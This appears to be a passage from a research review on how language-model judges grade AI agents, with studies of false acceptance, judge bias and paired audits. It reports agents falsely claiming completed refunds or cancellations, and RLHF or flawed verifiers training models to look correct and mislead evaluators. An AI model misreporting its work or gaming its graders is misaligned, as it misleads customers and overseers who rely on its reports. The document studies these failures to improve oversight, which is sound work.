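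The simple rule also caught all 11, but applying it requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change, and a company does not know that about requests from real customers. The rule would also pass an agent that refunded the wrong order, because a change was due and one occurred. Eleven cases are too few to estimate precise rates, but they show that a judge can approve nearly every instance of one kind of failure while giving very stable verdicts.

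The database check also misses some policy violations. Im cites an analysis of tau2-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the database ended up correct. Cao and colleagues used a broader definition that includes skipped checks and invented statements, and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the tau-bench conversations that the benchmark counts as successes. If one agent commits these violations more often than another, a judge that enforces the policy will appear to have an error rate that depends on the agent when it is scored against the benchmark's reward. The same is true of a judge that follows the reward when it is scored against human labels for compliance.

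Deployed services seldom have a record of the correct outcome, so they rely on language-model judges. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the built-in judge of a commercial food-ordering agent with human review of the agent's conversations. It shows that an automatic quality check can miss most of the recurring defects that human reviewers find. Because it covered only one agent, it can't show whether such a check misses more defects for some agents than for others.

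### Agents that claim success falsely

An agent might tell a customer that her refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. One would expect this kind of failure to fool a judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and measures how often agents do it.

The larger dataset contains 9,876 tau2-bench trajectories from eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failures, and in 44% it admitted it could not finish, handed the customer to a human or asked permission to continue. The remaining 20% were ambiguous. A person who read 200 of the clear cases agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of them.

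The smaller dataset comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret any wording. The agent had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with such a record.

The share of failures with a false claim varied widely between model families:

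| Benchmark | Model family | Failures with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | GPT-5.2 | 13% |
| tau2-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | about 30–35% |
| tau2-bench | Gemini 3 and GLM-5 | about 40–50% |
| tau2-bench | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 79% |
| AppWorld | LLaMA-3 | 67% |
| AppWorld | DeepSeekCoder | 89% |

The agents in this table differ in how often they make false claims. The table doesn't show whether judges make different errors on different agents, because Advani tested the judges on all the families together and reports only the combined results.

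A judge's false acceptance rate would depend on how often an agent falsely claims success if the judge passed failures with such claims more readily than other failures. Suppose a judge passes 60% of failures with a false claim and 30% of the rest. Its false acceptance rate would be 34% for an agent with GPT-5.2's share of false claims and 54% for one with Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, even if it treated similar conversations the same way. These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for each family.

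The differences in false claims between model families may partly reflect which tasks each family failed. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check and change things, only 3% of failures contained a false claim, compared with 45% for airline tasks and about 47% for retail. A family whose failures were mostly in telecom would have a low rate of false claims for that reason alone. The figures also don't suggest that false claims simply increase with ability, since GPT-5.2, a leading model when it was released, made the fewest.

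Advani's judges were poor at detecting false success. Advani tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, each with five sets of instructions. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.64. Giving some of the judges the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, did not raise the best score.

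Advani's proposed explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used such language than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. When a judge compared two failed trajectories, it usually rated the one in which the agent admitted failure as the clearer failure.

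This fits the idea that a false claim makes a failure convincing, but it does not show that the wording is the cause. An agent that admits failure has often also transferred the customer to a human or stopped before making any change, and either action would make the failure easier to spot. The judge favored false successes over honest failures under all five sets of instructions, including one where it never saw the closing message and another where it saw none of the agent's language. If the closing words were the main cause, removing them should have weakened the preference considerably.

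A small experiment suggests that the wording has some effect on verdicts. GPT-4o rewrote the last message in each of 50 honest failures to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Two judges then each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 conversations. The experiment had no control rewrite that kept the original meaning, so some of those changes may be ordinary instability. With coding patches, by contrast, Li's randomized test found no average increase in false acceptance when the agent's final message was added.

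The best AUROC for judges on AppWorld was 0.54, which is weaker evidence than it appears for Advani's reading that judges again failed to detect false success. The test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would be equally sure of failure in every case and would score 0.5.

A simple classifier did much better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained it on word patterns in labeled trajectories, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not used in training. Learning from this benchmark's labels gave it an advantage the judges lacked, but its success means that the transcripts contain usable clues.

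Only the classifier's results break down detection errors by family. When Advani trained it on seven families and tested it on the one left out, its AUROC was 0.957 for Claude Opus 4.5 but 0.847 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the family with the most false claims. So a detector fitted to some agents can work less well on another, at least when it relies on vocabulary. A language-model judge might not behave the same way.

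### Twenty-five agents compared in pairs

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) makes a wider comparison, covering 25 agents built on models from six providers. Many were the same model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The paper studies a common way of choosing which agent to release, in which one language model plays the customer, another grades the conversation, and the developer promotes the agent with the higher average grade. The agents worked on tau2-bench's retail and airline tasks. The judge read the whole conversation, including tool calls, and rated the service from 1 to 7, prioritizing policy compliance and resolving the customer's problem.

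Across all 25 agents, the average grades from the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark's reward. Three other judges had correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The result barely changed when a model from a different provider played the customer.

The agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, so much of this agreement came from telling very weak agents from very strong ones. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore also compared the agents in pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the agent with the lower reward in only 0.9% of the 211 pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten points, but in 31% of the 87 pairs with a smaller difference. Among the 11 strongest agents, none of the four judges' rankings had a statistically significant correlation with the reward.

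An error rate of 31% is high for a developer choosing between two good agents, but it is not by itself evidence that the judge makes different errors for different agents. The reward is also an estimate from a limited number of conversations, and most agents' success rates have a standard error of three or four points. If two agents truly differ by four points, and their rates have independent standard errors of four points each, the reward will rank the worse agent higher about one time in four. A judge that ranked every such pair correctly would then appear to rank the worse agent higher in about a quarter of them.

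The judge's average grades also contain sampling noise, and ordinary shrinking narrows the gaps between close agents further. A judge with the same error rates for all 25 agents would therefore also make many mistakes on close pairs and almost none on distant ones. In 12 of the 87 close pairs, the two agents are the same model at different temperatures, so they may hardly differ at all. Excluding these pairs leaves the rate at 32%.

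Bodhwani and colleagues argue that noise is not the whole explanation. Resampling the models gave a 95% interval of 11.6% to 50.0% for the close pairs, and even the lower end is far above 0.9%. This shows close pairs are harder, but noise alone would also predict that. Their better argument comes from comparing five sets of grades. At least one set contradicted the reward on 60 of the close pairs, but all five did so on only four. If the reward had put those pairs in the wrong order, accurate graders should have contradicted it together more often.

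That argument makes it unlikely that noise in the reward explains everything, but noise in each judge's grades would also produce scattered disagreements. Elsewhere, Bodhwani and colleagues describe the judges as mostly making the same mistakes, since averaging all four left the error rate at 31%. The error rate fell to 14.8% when the judge declined to rank pairs whose grades differed by no more than sampling noise, which suggests that noise matters a good deal. Bodhwani and colleagues, however, attribute the limit to how finely the reward can distinguish agents.

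Human approval would not have been a better measure. Three people who did not know the outcomes rated 150 of the study's conversations for how satisfied a customer would be. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the task, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample. A judge that matched these ratings perfectly would not have helped predict the reward.

The individual rankings are a stronger hint of agent-dependent error than the 31% figure. As judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both put the three OpenAI agents in their top three places, but those agents ranked third, seventh and ninth by the reward. One of them, GPT-5.4 at the higher temperature, succeeded on 74% of tasks, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.6 at the same setting. The standard errors are about three points each, so the 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet Claude Opus 4.8,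 also an Anthropic model, gave GPT-5.4 the higher average grade, 5.51 to 5.00.

Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to a shared preference for the OpenAI agents' style, but they did not test that explanation. The pattern is also one of many that could have stood out among 25 agents. The grades measure quality of service as well as success, so the OpenAI agents may have earned some of their lead by handling customers better. Average grades can't distinguish better service from leniency toward the agents' failures. Telling them apart would require comparing the judge's grades for failed conversations on the same tasks.

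## Experiments on what makes a failure convincing

Judges pass the failed patches of strong coding agents more often than those of weak ones, even on the same issue, but comparing existing agents can't show why. Strong agents may write better reports, come closer to a solution, belong to a different model family or have had different training. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one of these things and keep the others the same.

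| Possible explanation | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports are confident or fluent | The wording of its messages | Its actions, the tool results and the outcome |
| Its failures are closer to a correct solution | How much of the attempt is wrong | The task, the style of the attempt and the fact that it failed |
| The judge is weaker than the agent | The judge's ability | The trajectories, the instructions and what the judge can see |
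| The judge favors its own model family | The judge's family | The trajectories, and the judge's ability and general strictness |
| Training rewarded the agent for looking right | The reward used in training | The starting model and the training tasks |

These explanations can overlap. Training that rewards approval, for example, might work by teaching an agent to write confident reports.

### Adding the agent's closing message

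In the main coding experiment, the judges never saw the message an agent writes when it finishes. Li added it back in a randomized test, using 21 agents whose records included such a message and 100 issues, for 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Each of three judges graded every patch three times: on its own, with the agent's message about it, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The unrelated message serves as a placebo, separating the effect of what an agent claims about this patch from the effect of adding text in that agent's style.

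Li collected new verdicts on the patches alone instead of reusing the earlier ones. This was sensible because the judges repeated only 88% to 92% of their earlier verdicts on identical material. The table gives the change in the false acceptance rate, in percentage points, on about 820 failed patches.

| Judge | Own message compared with patch alone | 95% interval | Own message compared with unrelated message |
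|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 | −4.16 to +0.99 | −1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 | −2.84 to +1.67 | +0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 | −1.83 to +3.51 | +0.73 |

Li predicted that the message would raise false acceptance. Two of the three estimates showed a decrease instead, and all three p-values were 1.0 after correction for multiple tests. The message also changed the true acceptance rate by less than half a point for every judge. A large average effect is therefore unlikely when a judge reads a short message beside a patch, though the intervals do not rule out an increase of one to three and a half points.

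The message may still help some agents and hurt others. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the effect ranged from −20 to +11 points across agents, somewhat more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.032). But each agent had only about 39 failed patches, so a change of 20 points amounts to eight verdicts. The other two judges also showed no such variation.

The result also doesn't necessarily apply to judges that read whole trajectories. A web or customer-service agent describes its progress at many points, and the judge may have to decide whether to believe those descriptions. Advani's experiment also rewrote admissions of failure as claims of success, whereas Li added whatever the agent had written. If judges react mainly to honest admissions, and coding agents seldom make them, both results could be right.

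### Inserting faults into correct runs

A researcher can also introduce a fault into a run known to be correct, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did with a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs by following the company's procedure exactly: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund or escalate the case, and reply. A program then made one edit to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check, and replayed the edited actions so that the tool results stayed consistent. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. All 400 labels are exact, which avoids the doubts about faulty tests that affect the coding results.

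Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply cannot detect them, because it receives the same text as it would for the correct run. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used this way still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, which could be mistaken for an ability to detect many of them.

The judge tended to flag certain situations whether or not anything had gone wrong. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs that ended in escalation because the return was late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Fault types that occurred mostly in refund cases therefore had high detection rates.

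Mohammadi's remedy is **paired discrimination**, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of the correct originals of those runs that it flags. Paired discrimination is zero for the faults that the judge could not see.

The Youden index (J) is the flag rate on all faulty runs minus the flag rate on all correct runs. The judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones, so its J was 0.28. Its paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the same run before the edit, was only 0.16. J was higher because many of the faults were in situations where the judge also tended to flag correct runs, a distortion that pairing removes.

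Paired discrimination was also more stable than the apparent detection rate. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the invisible faults. Its apparent detection rate fell by up to 54 points on one type, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

The same Qwen model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. Each faulty run was one edit away from a correct one, so being nearly correct is not enough to make a failure convincing to a judge that has a written procedure to check against. The instructions also mattered, because when the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

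Another type of fault was an invented promise added to the reply, with no change to the agent's actions. The judge that checked each step flagged one of the four invented sentences all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge checked every step, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

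This experiment keeps the actions fixed and changes only the report, as a test of the first explanation requires. The judge often failed to detect false claims. But the actions in these runs were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a false claim leads a judge to grade a wrong action more leniently.

### Applying the measure to each agent

Mohammadi used a single scripted agent, so the experiment did not measure differences between agents. An evaluator could extend it by choosing tasks that two agents both completed, inserting the same faults into both agents' runs, and calculating paired discrimination for each agent.

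Suppose the judge rejects 70% of the faulty runs from each agent, but also rejects 10% of agent A's correct originals and 40% of agent B's. Its paired discrimination is then 60 points for A and 30 for B, a difference that can't be seen from the rejection rates on faulty runs alone. Both sets of runs contain the same faults, so the difference must come from the rest of the run, such as its length or the agent's writing style.

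If the judge had the same paired discrimination for both agents but still passed more of A's real failures, the cause would more likely be the kinds of mistake A makes. The evaluator would also have to record whether each fault appears in the material the judge receives. Otherwise, paired discrimination could be lower for one agent just because its reply never mentions the step that went wrong.

Inserted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that measuring what a judge misses requires errors from the model it will check, because a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that model tends to make.

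A small trial by Mohammadi supports this concern. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ran the support desk itself for 60 episodes, and an automatic check found 13 failures, in all of which the model had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had inserted. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that read like a resolution, while none of the inserted stops did. Thirteen failures is a small sample, and because the same model was both agent and judge, favoritism or a shared blind spot could have contributed to the misses.

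### Making one agent worse on purpose

Bodhwani and colleagues used the same model throughout and impaired its performance. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks in 12 configurations, all with the same prompt and tools, and collected 720 conversations. Four configurations had severe restrictions, such as a very low limit on the length of each output or on the number of steps.

The average reward fell from 0.66 for the good configurations to 0.05 for the restricted ones. The policy-aware judge used the same criteria as for the 25 agents, and its grades, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.54 to 0.21. Satisfaction hardly changed. The average rating from a language model that took a customer's point of view and didn't see the tool calls fell from 4.7 to 4.1 out of 7. The average human rating fell from 3.8 to 3.3.

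Equal error rates could explain the judge's smaller drop. If its grades behaved like pass rates, equal error rates with a J of about 0.54 would shrink a 61-point drop to 33 points.

Comparing two of the restricted configurations is more informative. One could take only six steps. The other had a very low output limit and a high temperature, and it stopped at the first error. Neither completed a single task, so any difference between their grades is a difference in how the judge treated failures:

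| Configuration | Reward | Policy-aware judge (1–7) | Human satisfaction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps only | 0.00 | 2.70 | 4.64 |
| Short outputs, stops at first error | 0.00 | 1.65 | 2.69 |

Bodhwani and colleagues explain that the six-step agent was cut off mid-task but seemed helpful at every turn. The judge even gave it a higher average grade than a third restricted configuration that completed 20% of its tasks (2.70 versus 2.27). The failures looked different, but the model, prompt and tasks were the same throughout, so neither the model's general ability nor its family can explain the difference.

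This is good evidence that how a failure looks can affect a judge's grade. It doesn't show how many more failures a judge would pass, because both configurations' averages are well below the middle of the scale. It also concerns interrupted conversations, whereas 96.5% of the failures among the study's 25 ordinary agents came from conversations that ended normally.

### Stronger models and stronger judges

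The link between ability and convincing failures also appears outside agent tasks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had the same 15 models grade the solutions. For each model and problem, the graders saw eight solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible. The graders passed a substantially larger share of the wrong solutions when they came from stronger models, but only a slightly larger share of the right ones. Judges of coding agents showed the same pattern.

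As a result, a shared grader could hide most of the difference between two models. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions that GPT-4o had accepted, the accuracy gap between a small and a larger Gemma 2 model shrank by 75.7%. GPT-4o was better at catching the small model's mistakes than the larger model's, so the small model's remaining solutions were nearly as accurate as the larger model's.

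Task mix does not obviously explain these results. The graders recognized correct solutions more often on easy problems, but how often they rejected wrong ones had no clear relationship with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem, which is close to the measure Li used to look for near misses. As the share of other agents that solved a task increased, false acceptance rose on web tasks, fell on coding tasks, and showed no clear trend in Zhou and colleagues' data. If failures on widely solved tasks are near misses, then near misses are not consistently more convincing than other failures.

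The judge may not be good enough to follow a stronger model's work. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem-solvers were generally better graders, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. But when the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was little better at grading them than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The same 15 models wrote and graded the solutions, so the study could not test a judge far more capable than every model it graded.

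Bodhwani and colleagues compared judges with agents by running three of their judges as customer-service agents. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 82% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 84%, close to the best agent's 87%, yet neither could reliably order the strongest agents. GPT-5.4 was the weakest agent of the three, at 77%, but its ranking of all 25 agents correlated with the reward at 0.94, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.5.

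The coding results support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Sol passed far fewer failures than the smaller GPT-5 mini, but its leniency was linked to the agent's ability at least as closely as GPT-5 mini's was. A judge that makes fewer errors may still make them unevenly across agents.

Difficulty can also limit judges of any size. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) has 3,808 records containing requests to an agent, each with a sequence of tool calls known to be correct. The researchers varied difficulty by rewording each request to make it more ambiguous, without changing the underlying task or the correct sequence. Five models proposed sequences of calls, and a program scored each proposal on the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and whether they covered the whole request. Six judges scored the same four aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1.

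Agreement with the program's scores fell as the requests became harder, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when the judges did not see the correct sequence. Without that sequence, agreement on the hardest requests was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, which ranged from a model with 20 billion parameters to leading commercial models. Asking the judges to reason step by step added at most 0.3 points. More detailed scoring instructions helped one combination of judge and agent by 4.8 to 6.5 points, but helped another less and made it worse on hard requests.

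These percentages measure the average distance between two scores, so 80% does not mean that four out of five verdicts were right. They also combine wrong passes with wrong rejections. Agreement could fall because the agents made more mistakes on ambiguous requests, even if the judge's error rates stayed the same. When a request is vague, a judge may reasonably accept a sequence that differs from the official one. The results are a good reason to compare agents on the same tasks, but they don't show that judges are more lenient with stronger agents.

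### Judges and their own model family

The best evidence for family favoritism comes from having two judges grade the same conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher grades than GPT-5.5 overall, and that the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. When they compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4, the corresponding difference was 0.67 points. They interpret this as the Claude judges favoring their own family.

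The figures show that the judges disagree about Claude agents, but not which judge is wrong. The benchmark's reward suggests that GPT-5.5 may be too harsh. The agent with the highest reward of the 25 was a configuration of Claude Opus 4.6, which Claude Opus 4.8 ranked fourth and GPT-5.5 ranked ninth. GPT-5.5 ranked all six Claude agents lower than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked five of the six lower than the reward did, so strong favoritism seems unlikely.

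The calculation also has a statistical problem, because it removes a constant difference in strictness between the judges but not a difference in how widely they spread their grades. Most of the Claude agents were strong, while the comparison group included all the weakest agents. If Claude Opus 4.8 spread its grades more widely than GPT-5.5, it would appear to favor Claude agents even if it only favored strong agents.

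In Li's results for web agents, a Claude 3.7 judge accepted the Claude agent's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks (95% interval 0.6 to 10.7). This was close to the average across all 15 evaluators, who accepted that agent's failures 5.0 points more often. A Llama judge accepted the Llama agent's failures 7.9 points less often than other agents' failures, which was also close to the average for all evaluators.

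In one result that fits favoritism, a Qwen judge accepted the Qwen agent's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents' (interval 2.0 to 20.2). But 11 of the 14 same-family contrasts Li examined were not distinguishable from zero. Favoritism may contribute to some judges' errors, but it can't explain leniency toward strong agents in general, because judges from several companies were lenient toward the same agents.

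### Training that rewards looking right

Training could make an agent's failures more convincing if it rewards approval instead of success. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's ratings to build a reward model, which predicts what people will approve of, and then train a language model to score well on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is an early study of this risk. Its main result, as Li summarizes it, is that such training can make human evaluators more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

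Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The model's work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, and its unconvincing explanations often left people unsure. A change in approval can therefore overstate or understate the change in correctness. The same evaluator could have different error rates on two agents of similar ability if only one had learned to persuade.

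That evidence concerns human evaluators and older models. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies training against an automatic verifier with a deliberate flaw. In one set of experiments, the verifier could pass a wrong answer if the answer's length fell within a certain range. In most settings, the false acceptance rate stayed below 30% throughout training, but in some it rose to around 50%. This tended to happen when the range was wide or included the length the model's answers would have reached anyway.

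The verifier's rule stayed the same during training, so the rise came from changes in the model's output. Training can therefore create agent-dependent error even when the judge is fixed, although a rule about length is much simpler than any a language-model judge is likely to apply. To test the explanation on real agents, a researcher could train one copy of an agent on a judge's verdicts and another on test results, then compare how often that judge passes each copy's failures on the same tasks.

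## Checking the judge on the agents being compared

A developer who must choose between two versions this week needs to know how far the judge's errors shift that comparison. They can measure this without knowing why the judge errs, but they need reference labels on the right trajectories.

### Re-grading old outputs

Some monitoring tools keep a set of human-labeled outputs and have the judge grade them again at regular intervals. A provider can update a commercial judge without telling its customers, so a falling score may mean a worse product or a stricter judge. The monitor in *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) mixes labeled outputs, called anchors, into the judge's normal work and tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an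 ordinary significance test after every new result, gave false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

The anchors and their labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can move the gap. As Yitao Li points out, this also means that anchors cannot reveal errors caused by a new agent's outputs. In the running example, the judge's false acceptance rate is 35% on the old version and 20% on the new one, but it stays at 35% on anchors taken from the old version. The judged success rate falls from 57.5% to 52.5% after the release. If that drop triggers an alarm while the gap on the anchors stays the same, Li's rule would attribute the drop to the product, even though the new version is better.

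### A test for agent-dependent error

To find out whether a judge treats agents differently on the same task, an evaluator needs verdicts and reference labels for several agents on shared tasks. The name-shuffling test that Li used has four steps:

1. Group the trajectories that share both a task and a reference label, such as all the failed patches for one issue.
2. Calculate each agent's acceptance rate and measure how much the rates vary between agents.
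3. Shuffle the agents' names within each group, leaving the verdicts in place, and measure the variation again.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The p-value is the share of results, counting the real one, that show at least as much variation as the real one.

Suppose four agents fail an issue and the judge passes two of the patches. If the judge's errors depend only on the issue, every pair of agents was equally likely to be the one passed. One issue can't rule this out, but if the same two agents benefit on issue after issue, few random shuffles of the verdicts within each issue will produce as much variation between agents. Groups with only one agent, or in which every trajectory got the same verdict, add no information.

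Li's original measure for the second step combined each agent's successes and failures. In simulations with six agents, it detected a judge that was more lenient with stronger agents' failures in 82% of runs, but it never detected a judge that was stricter with them. Stronger agents already have higher acceptance rates because they succeed more often, so leniency toward their failures widens the spread in acceptance rates, while strictness narrows it. A second measure, which treats successes and failures separately, detected each kind of judge in about 60% of runs, so it makes sense to report both measures.

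If agents attempt each task several times, the evaluator has to keep one agent's attempts together when shuffling. Even then, a low p-value shows only that the judge treats some agents differently, not which of two agents is better.

### The paired audit

A **paired audit** addresses that question directly. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the benchmark, obtains reference labels for both agents on each one, and compares their success rates. The labels alone give a valid estimate, and the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can make it more precise. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

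estimated gap = labeled gap on audited tasks + w × (judged gap on all tasks − judged gap on audited tasks)

The weight w determines how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. Suppose the judged gap in the running example is −5 points over the whole benchmark. On 80 audited tasks, the new version is 7 points ahead according to the labels and 2 points behind according to the judge. The judged gap is less negative on the audited tasks than on the whole benchmark, so the sample probably favors the new version slightly. With w at 0.5, the estimate is 7 + 0.5 × (−5 + 2), or 5.5 points.

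The judge ranks the wrong version ahead throughout, but its errors can only make the estimate less precise, not bias it. Over many random draws of audited tasks, the judged gap on those tasks averages out to the judged gap on all tasks, so the term in parentheses averages zero however the judge errs. The labeled gap averages out to the true gap, so the estimate does too.

This depends on random sampling. Ameur and colleagues show that an evaluator may be more likely to label some trajectories than others, as long as every trajectory has a known chance above zero of being labeled and the calculation weights each label by the inverse of that chance. Labeling only the conversations that customers complained about would not meet this condition, because the other conversations would have no chance of being labeled.

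Li simulated audits by repeatedly drawing 80 tasks from benchmarks that already had all their labels. The table gives the average width of the 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Labels alone | With judge, w = 1 | With judge, w tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 14.9 | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| AgentRewardBench | 15.8 | 17.6 | 13.8 |

Using the judge's verdicts with a tuned weight made the intervals 5% narrower on SWE-bench and 13% narrower on AgentRewardBench. Giving the verdicts full weight was worse than ignoring them. Choosing more of the tasks on which the judge's two verdicts differed didn't help on SWE-bench either, where the interval was 15.0 points wide.

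The tuned intervals contained the true gap in about 94% of the simulated audits. Intervals based on the judge alone contained it in 80% of the SWE-bench comparisons and in half of the retail comparisons on tau-bench. Tuning the weight on very few labels makes the intervals too narrow, and coverage dropped to about 90% with 20 tasks. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

Even so, an interval 14 points wide extends about seven points either side of the estimate, and half of Li's version pairs differed by less than five. An audit of 80 tasks helps prevent confident mistakes about such pairs, but it often won't show which version is better.

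Ordinary intervals are unreliable when someone keeps adding labels and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of an agent's success rate, recalculating the interval after each of 3,000 episodes. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

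### Why the judge saves so few labels

How much the judge helps in a paired audit depends on ρ, the correlation across tasks between the judged difference between the two agents and the true difference. When the judge's scores are given the best weight, each label is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. The median ρ was 0.21 on SWE-bench and 0.46 on AgentRewardBench, so at those medians a label is as informative as 1.05 and 1.27 labels without a judge, respectively.

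These correlations are low because close versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their outcomes differ on 75 of 300 tasks, the true difference on the other 225 is zero, so the judge adds noise whenever it passes one version and rejects the other on one of those 225. The judge can help only on the 75, and on both benchmarks the judges were also less accurate on tasks where the outcomes differed.

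Li derives how much of the judge's usual benefit survives. Call the gain the amount by which 1/(1 − ρ²) exceeds 1. For a judge with equal error rates on two similar versions,

gain for the gap = gain for one success rate × (1 − r) / (1 − e)

where r is the correlation between the versions' outcomes and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r is 0.6 and e is 0.2, half of the gain remains. Real judges do not have equal error rates, but the measured figure was similar, with a median a little under half on both benchmarks.

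The same quantities determine how many tasks an audit needs. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap,

n = 1 / { 1/N + Δ² / [7.85 × S² × (1 − ρ²)] }

Here N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, Δ is the gap to detect and S² is the variance of the task-by-task differences. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection.

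If a benchmark has 300 tasks and two versions' outcomes differ on 25% of them, with a gap of five points, S² is (0.25 − 0.05²) × 300/299, or 0.2483. Without a judge, ρ is zero and the second term is 0.0025 / (7.85 × 0.2483), or 0.00128. Adding 1/300 gives 0.00462, and its inverse, rounded up, is 217 tasks. The number falls to 202 with a judge whose ρ is 0.46, and to 214 with the SWE-bench median ρ of 0.21.

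| What the developer wants to know | Without a judge | With a judge (ρ = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is better on these 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| Which version will be better on future tasks of this kind | 778 | 613 |

The saving in the first row is only 7% because an audit that labels two-thirds of the benchmark leaves few tasks for the judge to help with. The second row drops the 1/N term, since the supply of future tasks is unlimited. The saving rises to 21%, but the number of labeled tasks needed exceeds the size of the benchmark with or without the judge. A few hundred tasks therefore can't reliably settle a five-point difference of this kind.

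Each task needs two labels, one per version, so 217 tasks need 434 labels. When software tests supply the labels, the developer may as well run the tests on the whole benchmark and leave the judge out. The trade-off matters when people have to label the tasks.

### Calibrating by type of trajectory

Developers would need far fewer new labels if they could reuse old ones. A single pair of error rates does not carry over between agents, but separate rates for each type of trajectory might. Ameur and colleagues work out what this requires. The evaluator sorts trajectories into types by features such as length, estimates F and J for each type, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction within each type and averages the results over the new agent's trajectories.

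This gives the right answer under three conditions. The judge must treat trajectories with the same features and outcome the same way, whichever agent produced them. Its J must not be zero for any type the new agent produces. The old labels must include both successes and failures for each of those types.

The last condition is expensive. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues used four levels of length, four families of task and three levels of tool use, which makes 48 types. They counted a type as covered if it had at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures:

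| Old labels | New agent's trajectories of a covered type | Average error in its success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Labeling a random 12% of the new agent's own trajectories kept the average error at 1.8 to 2.0 points. Ameur and colleagues do not give the number of trajectories in the simulation, so we can't compare the two methods at equal numbers of labels. The comparison does show that old labels are slow to fill in the types needed for a new agent.

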